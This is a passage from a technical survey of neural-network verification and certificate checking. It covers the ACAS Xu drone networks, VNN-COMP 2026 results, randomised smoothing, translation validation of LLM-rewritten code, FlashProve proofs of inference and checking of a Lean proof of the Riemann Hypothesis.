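which is 1 if all three parts are false and 0 if at least one is true. For each variable, the network also adds a term such as $A - \max(0, 2A - 1)$, which is zero when $A$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output is the sum of all these terms. It can reach zero only if some assignment satisfies every condition. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output stays above zero could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

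Many individual cases are still easy. An annual competition for verifiers includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, four tools gave the right answer for all 100.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers first computed a large table of the best advice for each situation. They then trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and together these networks are about 1,000 times smaller than it. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: carry on, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. The system chooses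 among the 45 networks based on its previous advice and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. Dedicated verification tools at the time could handle only a single layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a tool that extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The tool starts from values that may break some neurons' on-or-off rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that the networks always advise carrying on if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course. They also proved local robustness around certain inputs.

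Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 standard questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

Even a full set of proofs would not show that the drone avoids collisions, because each property concerns a single run of a network. In flight, the system runs in a *closed loop*, in which it issues new advice every second and each turn changes its next input. Suppose a network has been proved to always order a turn when an aircraft is approaching head-on. It could still order a left turn one second and a right turn the next, so that the drone flies almost straight into the other aircraft even though every piece of advice satisfies the property.

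Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They worked backwards from collisions, which they defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. For each group of collisions, they calculated where the aircraft would have been one second earlier under each possible piece of advice, then ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given that advice there. If so, they went back another second. A chain of these steps that reaches a starting distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, describes a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

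To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. The rounded system was unsafe. They then made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to a collision.

This is consistent with the earlier proofs. Katz and colleagues proved facts about single decisions in particular regions, while a collision can result from a long series of decisions that each satisfy those properties or fall outside those regions. Bak and Tran also made assumptions that favored the system: perfect sensors, instant response to advice, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions cannot be safe in general, since real operation includes them. With tighter limits on the drone's own speed, Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system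 safe.

Closed-loop proofs work for small controllers. One approach is to train a second network to compute a quantity that behaves like energy, then prove that this quantity falls at every step, so the system must settle down. The 2026 competition had 80 questions of this kind about a simulated drone, using a network of only 275 weights, and the two best tools answered all of them. But the simulation computed the drone's motion with a small network trained to imitate the physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that imitation is accurate.

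### What verifiers can do now

In the competition, researchers propose networks, properties and time limits, and the organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition ranked 13 tools on 3,373 questions in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also won in 2025, when it settled 2,575 questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The questions differed between the two years, so the totals do not measure progress.

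Results for the winner on six of the 2026 problem sets show how much they vary:

| Networks | Weights | Time limit per question | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
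| Photo classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 photo classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The 94% figure is flattering because participants vote on which problem sets count in the main track, and nearly a third of the questions concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without those questions, the winner's share drops to 91%. The figure also counts counterexamples as successes, which is fair to the tool but means that a high score doesn't show that the networks have the properties being checked.

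Most of the questions about images concern local robustness. Other sets of questions concern whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay close to physical limits, whether a database index makes only small errors, or whether an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life moves in the right direction when its inputs change.

A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer in the competition, yet the winner proved every property posed for VGG16. Some of those properties concern changes to only one pixel, which probably leave most neurons fixed as on or off. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, contain operations that do not split into two linear pieces. The competition's transformers are simplified, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of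 test images correctly.

Researchers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, a task on which ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy. One of these specially trained networks classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is right and stays the same when each pixel value changes by up to 2 levels out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels classifies 57.2% correctly, with proofs for only 35.5% of the test images.

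Proving properties of language models is much further off. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The number and variety of inputs are also a problem. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and two prompts that differ by one word can mean opposite things. A language model also adds each token it produces to its own input, so a proof about one run of the network covers only one token of the answer.

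The sentence classifiers in the table are the closest the competition comes to language. One task is to decide whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers. Each box of inputs surrounds several rewordings of one sentence. Even so, the winner found a counterexample in 61% of these boxes.

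### Wrong verdicts and rounding errors

Verifiers have bugs like other software. The organisers of the 2026 competition counted 955 wrong or unsupported verdicts from a new tool called Agate, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and a total of 28 from five other tools, including one from the winner. Agate's author blames a last-minute bug that garbled its counterexamples. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 questions with no wrong verdicts, although an AI programming tool, Claude Code, wrote it in two months.

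These counts probably miss some errors. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. That set excludes questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to notice. ACT also gave ten wrong verdicts on other problem sets, which is a reason to be cautious about its 200 reported proofs.

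Rounding can cause errors even in code without bugs. Most proofs treat weights and sums as exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different machines add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each.

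Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the 2025 competition twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance of one part in a million. The second method accepted more counterexamples, so it marked more claimed proofs as wrong. The number of claimed proofs marked wrong rose from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling, while α,β-CROWN had none under either method. In 2026, the organisers stopped using such borderline counterexamples against tools that claimed a proof.

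A proof that is correct for exact arithmetic can be wrong for the program people run, because the program rounds its numbers, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2021) adjusted images until a complete verifier could only just prove the network robust around them. They then searched nearby and found images that the program labelled differently because of rounding errors.

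A verifier can guard against this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, provided it also allows for rounding in the deployed program. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, does its own calculations this way on ordinary processors. Another option is to round the network's inputs to a fixed grid and run the real network on every grid point. Bak and Tran point out that this works for any type of network. However, the network must have few inputs, and the deployed system must use the same arithmetic.

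The competition's organisers would eventually like to require each tool to produce proofs that another program can check. Users could then rely on the checker instead of trusting the verifier, although proof-checking programs can have bugs too.

### Guarantees from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* works on networks of almost any size, but it does not give certainty. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier from an existing one. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label.

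Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each pixel value, and the network gives the winning label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within a distance

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that moving the image a short way moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the cloud stays where it was. The worst possible network is one whose boundary between labels is a flat plane at right angles to the movement. For that network, the winning share falls to exactly one half at distance $R$, and for any other network it falls more slowly.

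With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the distance is 0.64. This is the ordinary straight-line distance, with each pixel value as one dimension running from 0 to 1. An attacker could put the whole change into a single pixel. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a typical photograph, each value changes by less than half a brightness level.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even if every copy gets the same label, the sample only shows that $p$ is at least 0.99993, so the guaranteed distance can't exceed about 3.8 times $\sigma$. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could guarantee a correct answer within a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the test images.

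The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so anyone relying on it has to run the network many times for each answer. More noise extends the distance the guarantee covers but also makes the images harder to recognise.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

A general-purpose verifier doesn't use any knowledge of how a particular network solves its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether someone who understood the network could write a much shorter proof. They studied small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so a computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all, but each extra number multiplies the work by 64.

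The researchers worked out that these networks attend most to the largest number and then copy it to the output. A proof can use this by checking how strongly each possible largest number outweighs each smaller one and assuming the worst about everything else. This involves far fewer cases than running every sequence. The result is a lower bound on the network's average accuracy, which is a weaker claim than a property of every input.

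Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave better bounds. But shorter proofs tended to give weaker bounds. Real weights contain small irregularities that no explanation accounts for, and a proof has to cover the case where they all push towards a wrong answer at once. The researchers identify the build-up of these errors as a main obstacle.

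Later work extended the idea to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, a task with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. Explanations from earlier researchers gave no useful bound, so writing a proof is a demanding test of whether someone has understood a network. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, did similar work on part of a network that does clock arithmetic. All these tasks are small enough that trying every input is easy, and nobody has yet produced such a proof for a network with too many inputs to try easily.

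### What the proofs cover

Most properties that researchers have proved are either local robustness around chosen images or limits on the behaviour of controllers with a few inputs. A local robustness proof shows that the network gives the same label to all images close to a chosen one. It does not show that the label is right, which would require defining, say, a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and it does not cover the next image the camera takes.

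Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, tried to cover more of the input space by using larger regions. They grouped about 2.7 million ACAS Xu inputs with known answers into clusters and tried to prove that the network gives the same advice throughout each one. This worked for 125 regions, and in 52 more they could rule out particular wrong answers. The proofs do not apply outside those regions, so the drone would still need a check at run time. They propose a monitor that checks the inputs during operation and switches to a safe action when one falls outside.

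Retraining a network changes its weights and invalidates the old proofs, so they must be redone. Checking each output avoids this problem because the check does not depend on the weights. It also deals with one case at a time instead of a whole region of inputs.

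## Checking each output with a certificate

Checking a single output is even easier if the producer supplies a certificate showing why the output is correct. The producer has already searched for the answer, so it can include whatever makes the answer easy to confirm.

Suppose a host wants to seat 60 guests at two tables so that no one sits with an enemy. If a program answers that this is possible, it can supply a seating plan, and a checker can go through the list of enemies to confirm that the plan separates each pair. An answer of "impossible" is much harder to check on its own, since there are more than $10^{17}$ plans to rule out. But the program can also supply a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the first and last, who are also enemies, would end up at the same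 table. The checker only has to count the guests in the ring and look up each neighboring pair in the list.

McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use this problem, stated in terms of graphs, as their first example. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input $x$ and returns an output $y$ with a certificate $w$. A checker $C$ reads all three, and somebody proves once that

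$$C(x, y, w) = \text{accept} \;\Rightarrow\; y \text{ is a correct output for } x.$$

The proof does not depend on how the program found $y$ or $w$, so the program can be a neural network. The user also doesn't need to know that every impossible seating problem contains an odd ring. That fact means a good program can always find a certificate, but the checker is sound without it. A rejection is weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the answer may be right even when the certificate is wrong.

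### A production plan and its proof

A workshop earns \$40 on each table and \$30 on each chair. A table takes one hour and two boards, a chair takes one hour and one board, and the workshop has 40 hours and 60 boards. For $t$ tables and $s$ chairs, neither of them negative, the problem is to maximise

$$40t + 30s \quad \text{subject to} \quad t + s \le 40, \quad 2t + s \le 60.$$

This is a *linear program*. Suppose a solver returns 20 tables and 20 chairs as its output, and the numbers 20 and 10 as its certificate. The checker does three things:

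1. It confirms that the plan is possible. The plan uses 40 hours and $40 + 20 = 60$ boards.
2. It calculates the profit, which is $800 + 600 = 1{,}400$ dollars.
3. It multiplies the limit on hours by 20 and the limit on boards by 10, then adds them. This gives $40t + 30s \le 800 + 600 = 1{,}400$.

The left side of the last line is the profit, so no plan can earn more than \$1,400. This plan earns that much, so it is optimal. The two numbers solve the *dual* problem and act as prices for an hour and a board.

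If a faulty solver returns a plan that is not the best one, no valid certificate can prove that it is. Making 25 tables and 10 chairs is possible and earns \$1,300, but \$1,300 cannot be proved to be the maximum, because the plan that earns \$1,400 means any valid upper bound must be at least \$1,400.

In general, the input is a table of requirements $A$, limits $b$ and profits $c$. If the plan $y$ satisfies $Ay \le b$, the prices $w$ satisfy $A^\top w \ge c$, and no entry of either is negative, then

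$$c^\top y \;\le\; w^\top A y \;\le\; w^\top b.$$

The checker only has to multiply, add and compare. An imperfect certificate is also useful, which matters for a network that guesses its answers. With prices of 21 and 10, the bound rises to \$1,440, so the checker can still confirm that the plan falls at most \$40 short of the best plan.

Certifying algorithms became part of software practice partly because of a bug in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. The faulty program decided whether a network of points and lines can be drawn without any lines crossing. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, says that people discovered the error only after years of intensive use. LEDA's developers then made many of its programs supply certificates. Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn describe formal proofs that the checkers for some of these programs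 are correct. McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms.

### Checking rewritten programs

Compilers rewrite code in many small steps to make it faster. *Translation validation* checks each rewrite separately, using the original code as the specification. Alive2, a leading tool for the LLVM compiler framework, turns both versions into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for a counterexample, an input on which the new code does something the old code does not allow. If the solver shows that none exists, the rewrite is correct within the bounds of the check.

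Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, rewrite 149 loops to process several numbers at once. With up to 100 attempts per loop, GPT-4 produced a version that matched the original in tests on random inputs for 125 loops. The researchers then checked these versions with Alive2, simplifying its task somewhat. It proved 57 correct and 37 wrong, and could not decide 31, so at least 37 of the 125 programs that had passed the tests were wrong. In one of them, the original loop read from an array only under a certain condition, but the new one always read from it, which can cause faults that do not appear in every run.

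The 57 proofs depend on assumptions. Alive2 follows a loop for only a fixed number of rounds. The researchers also assumed that arrays do not overlap in memory and that the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of items the new code processes at once. If the new code processes eight at a time, the proof would not cover a call with ten numbers.

Alive2 does all the searching itself, whereas Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, have a language model, GPT-5.5, write a proof that Lean, a proof assistant, can check. Their tool, Trivet, proved all 74 of the valid rewrites in its test set and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. It can handle numbers of any width and some loops of any length. On 30 valid rewrites that Alive2 can also handle, Alive2 proved 20 and timed out on the other 10 after two hours each. This comparison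 favors Trivet, because the researchers chose half of the 30 for being hard for tools like Alive2. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per rewrite and Trivet typically took about eight minutes, so it makes sense to try Alive2 first.

A producer that writes the certificate must not be able to change the claim being checked. Trivet rejects a proof that contains placeholders, relies on unusual axioms, or alters the theorem or either version of the code.

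In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents for faster versions of 189 small functions, each with a proof that it gives the same result as the original on every input. The agents succeeded for 156, although the median speedup was only 12%. A version proved equivalent to the original also keeps any bugs the original had. For real applications in C, C++, Go and Rust, the researchers first had agents translate the code into Lean and checked the translation by testing, so the proofs do not cover the original programs.

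A correct rewrite may also fail to make a program faster. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) trained a model to imitate a conventional optimiser and used Alive2 to check the model's rewrites. They observed no errors, but only about 10% of the benchmark programs ran at least as fast as they did with the conventional optimiser.

### Proofs from satisfiability solvers

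Satisfiability solvers tackle 3-SAT and similar problems. If some set of yes-or-no values meets every condition, the values are their own certificate. If none does, the solver can write a proof. Take these four conditions:

- $A$ or $B$
- $A$ or not $B$
- not $A$ or $B$
- not $A$ or not $B$

The proof has two lines. The first is "$A$". To check it, the checker sets $A$ to false. The first condition then requires $B$ and the second forbids it, so $A$ must be true. The second line is "contradiction". It follows because, with $A$ true, the third condition requires $B$ and the fourth forbids it. On each line, the checker follows forced values until they conflict, without searching.

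Proofs for hard problems can be enormous. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that every colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 in red and blue contains three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ of the same colour with $a^2 + b^2 = c^2$. Their proof took up about 200 terabytes. Researchers have since formally verified several proof checkers, so a user does not have to trust the solver.

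A solver can therefore safely use suggestions from a neural network, for example on which variable to try next. Bad suggestions slow the search but cannot make a false proof pass the check. Alive2 lacks this protection. It accepts the result of a solver called Z3 without checking a proof, so Z3 is part of its trusted base.

### Certificates for controllers

A controller's commands are hard to certify one at a time, because whether a command is good depends on what follows. For example, some drone networks satisfied every property proved about them and still led to collisions. A certificate can instead cover the whole closed loop. Let $\pi(x)$ be the network's command in state $x$, and let $f(x, \pi(x))$ be the state one step later.

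One such certificate is the energy-like quantity from the closed-loop proofs for small controllers, called a *Lyapunov function* $V$. It is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at every step:

$$V\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < V(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region except the target.}$$

If the region consists of all states with $V$ below some level, the system cannot leave it. Under mild conditions on $V$ and $f$, the system settles at the target.

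A *barrier function* $B$ proves that a system can never reach a dangerous state from any of its starting states. $B$ is zero or negative in every starting state and positive in every dangerous one, and no step leads from a state with $B \le 0$ to one with $B > 0$.

For example, let $e$ be a drone's height above its target in metres, negative when the drone is below it, and suppose each command changes the height by $\pi(e)$ over the next second. Take $V = |e|$. A verifier proves that for every $e$ from 0.1 to 10, the command lies between $-1.5e$ and $-0.5e$, and that the mirror-image bounds hold below the target. The error then at least halves every second, so a drone that starts 10 metres off is within 10 centimetres after seven seconds. Closer to the target, small errors in the network's output matter more, so the verifier proves only that the drone stays within those 10 centimetres. The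 two proofs together also show that $B = |e| - 10$ is a barrier function. A drone that starts within 10 metres of its target height stays within 10 metres, so it cannot hit a ceiling 12 metres above the target.

$V$ and $B$ are hard to guess for systems with many variables, so researchers often train a second network to compute them. Nobody has to trust this second network, because a verifier checks the condition over the whole region.

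Such a certificate covers every command within the region, so the verifier needs to check it only once, before use. It remains valid until someone retrains the controller, provided that $f$ accurately models the drone, including the wind. Barrier functions can also filter commands during operation, as some runtime monitors do.

### Sending a rejection back

After a rejection, a counterexample makes the producer's next attempt more likely to succeed. One loop in the LLM-Vectorizer experiments multiplied the numbers in an array by 2, 4, 6 and so on. GPT-4's first version multiplied each of the first eight numbers by 2. A program compared its results with the original's and sent GPT-4 the differences. GPT-4's next version multiplied those eight numbers by 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 16, and Alive2 proved it correct.

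Without feedback, each additional success takes more retries. GPT-4 passed the random tests on 72 loops with one attempt per loop, 107 with ten and 125 with 100. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the compiler's analysis of why it could not vectorise a loop, the number of loops that passed on the first attempt rose from 72 to 96.

Refuting a rewrite is usually quicker than proving one correct. Trivet took about one minute on average to refute an invalid loop-free rewrite and 11 minutes to prove a valid one. Since nobody knows in advance whether a rewrite is valid, Trivet tries to prove and refute it at the same time, with at most five attempts at a counterexample and two hours in total. It also uses ordinary code to write the routine parts of each proof. On rewrites that GPT-5.5 could also handle without this help, it cut the average cost by 88% and the average time for a proof by 76%.

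Controllers can be trained in the same loop. In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Sicun Gao trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, while a solver searched for states that violated the Lyapunov condition. They added these states to the training data and repeated the process until the solver found no more. The loop may never finish, because the controller may be unstable or the network may not be able to represent a suitable function.

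Retrying any number of times is safe with a sound checker and only takes more time. If the outputs are checked by tests instead, a producer that keeps retrying may eventually find a wrong answer that passes. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-processor programs that one optimisation system had accepted.

### When there is no short certificate

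Some optimal answers have no simple certificate. Suppose a manager wants to form as many pairs as possible from people who are willing to work together. Mehlhorn's lecture slides, *Certifying Algorithms*, use a certificate that amounts to a group containing at least one person from every willing pair. Each pair the manager forms uses up a different member of the group, so there cannot be more pairs than members. If there are as many pairs as members, the answer is optimal. But if three people are all willing to work with each other, the manager can form only one pair, while the smallest such group has two members. A more elaborate certificate covers this case by also using the fact that three people can form at most one pair. For many scheduling and routing problems, nobody knows a short certificate that an answer is optimal.

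McConnell and colleagues prove that every deterministic program can supply certificates with little extra running time, provided someone has a proof that the program is correct. This doesn't help with neural networks, which need certificates because no one has such a proof. A certificate also can't show that an output is correct if the task, such as finding tumours in scans, has no specification.

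A check can also take too long. For example, Alive2 could not confirm in two hours that dividing one 32-bit whole number by another, dropping the remainder and multiplying the result by the divisor never gives more than the original number. Trivet confirmed it in under six minutes. A system that relies on the check has to treat a timeout as a rejection, so timeouts add to the false rejects.

### Proving which model wrote a reply

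A valid certificate can prove which model produced an answer without proving that the answer is correct. In November 2026, Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype that generates such proofs for language models. Without them, a provider could switch to a cheaper model and customers would have trouble noticing. The provider first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, then attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the fingerprint, the prompt and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights.

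The specification here is that these weights, run on this prompt, give this reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) likewise defines the correct output as whatever the model computes. A wrong answer, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, can therefore have a valid proof. *Sable* (2026), a similar system, includes the rule for when a reply ends in its specification, because otherwise a server could cut an answer short and still produce a valid proof.

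Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a common program for running language models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. One H100 processor can prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. The provider also has to prepare the weights once for every 16 million or so requests, which takes about 39 minutes. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that the comparison uses the time vLLM takes to read a text. Generating a reply token by token takes longer, so the overhead for an ordinary conversation would probably be lower.

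Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further restrictions. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens. It proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no random choice of words, so replies from a normal service could differ from the ones it can prove. Anthropic has a machine-checked proof that its slow verifier is sound. It has no such proof for its fast verifier, though the two agreed in every test. Anthropic also does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match exactly. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, there are no current plans to use the system at Anthropic or other laboratories.

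Such proofs could still be valuable to auditors because, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out, they could show that the model in service is the one outsiders evaluated.

Song proposes to prove that a model's ordinary arithmetic was done correctly by checking only a random sample of it. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Lowering the share it could skip to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

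## AI-written mathematical proofs and the programs that check them

A mathematical proof written in a formal language is a certificate for its theorem, and a program can check it step by step. Language models now write proofs far too long for anyone to read, so the main reason to believe these theorems is that the program accepted their proofs. The best-known case is a November 2026 proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

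### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. It treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a *term*, a piece of code that has that type. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" is a pair $(a, b)$ in which $a$ proves $A$ and $b$ proves $B$. A proof of "if $A$ and $B$, then $B$ and $A$" is a function that turns any proof of the first part into a proof of the second:

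$$(a, b) \mapsto (b, a).$$

A small program inside Lean, the *kernel*, checks this term in three steps:

1. The input is a pair, so $a$ has type $A$ and $b$ has type $B$.
2. The output is $(b, a)$, so its type is "$B$ and $A$".
3. The function therefore has the type "if $A$ and $B$, then $B$ and $A$", which matches the statement.

If the author had written $(a, b) \mapsto (a, b)$, the kernel would have derived "if $A$ and $B$, then $A$ and $B$" and rejected the proof, because that is not the statement being proved. Longer proofs nest many such terms inside each other. A proof that something holds for every whole number is a function that takes a number $n$ and returns a proof for that $n$. Sometimes the kernel also has to calculate, for example to confirm that $2 + 2$ and $4$ are the same number.

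People rarely write these terms by hand. They give commands such as "simplify" or "use induction on $n$", and a part of Lean much larger than the kernel turns the commands into a term. That part can have bugs, and a language model can produce bad commands, but the kernel checks the finished term without relying on either. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives this as the reason for keeping the kernel small and separate.

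A proof can also depend on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, one of which lets an author pick an element from any nonempty collection. An author can mark a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so these gaps are easy to find.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

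The zeros of the Riemann zeta function $\zeta(s)$, where $s$ is a complex number, determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. The function has zeros at $-2$, $-4$, $-6$ and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with Claude. Reading it at a minute per line would take one person about 140 years of full-time work. Alpöge had also generated an account in ordinary language, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he decided not to publish it. He admits that he has not yet mastered much of the mathematics involved, and that parts of his own summary paraphrase an AI-written one and might make no sense. A journal would probably not accept a conventional paper whose author admitted this, but the Lean kernel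 can check the proof whether or not its author understands it.

Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained what people should ask before they believe that an AI-written Lean proof is correct, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. There are four questions:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
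3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, according to the kernel and other checkers?

The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered yes to all four.

The first question needs a human reader. Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that $a^n + b^n \neq c^n$ for all natural numbers with $n \ge 3$. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. The Riemann Hypothesis is also short. Its statement comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and in ordinary notation it requires, for every complex number $s$,

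$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq -2(n+1) \text{ for } n = 0, 1, 2, \ldots,\quad s \neq 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The condition $s \neq 1$ is there because $\zeta$ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this work in a journal more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody chose the statement to suit the proof.

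Other statements are much harder to read. The AI company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the most complicated definitions. He thinks Axiom's proof is the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would usually make the theorem false.

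Compiling the code can be difficult because these projects are huge. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people have compiled Alpöge's code without errors.

Code that compiles could still prove the wrong statement, for instance if it came with an altered copy of Mathlib. The communities therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the statement in this file. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also compared all 8,322 Mathlib files with the official ones, byte by byte.

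Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published the verdicts of several checkers on the day of the release. By 22:05 UTC, they stood as follows:

| Check | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 modules | No errors | Finished at 16:43 |
| Official kernel, module by module | Accepted all | Finished at about 18:17 |
| lean4lean, module by module | Accepted all, five of them after he raised a limit on steps | Finished at about 21:55 |
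| nanoda, on the whole proof | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version, on the whole proof | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | Declined | No verdict |
| Official kernel, on the whole proof | Still running | No verdict |

The two programs that declined did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so their declining is not evidence against the proof. By the next day, the checkers that had accepted the whole proof included the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron. Sutherland's list of axioms contains only the three standard ones.

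### What mathematicians still have to do

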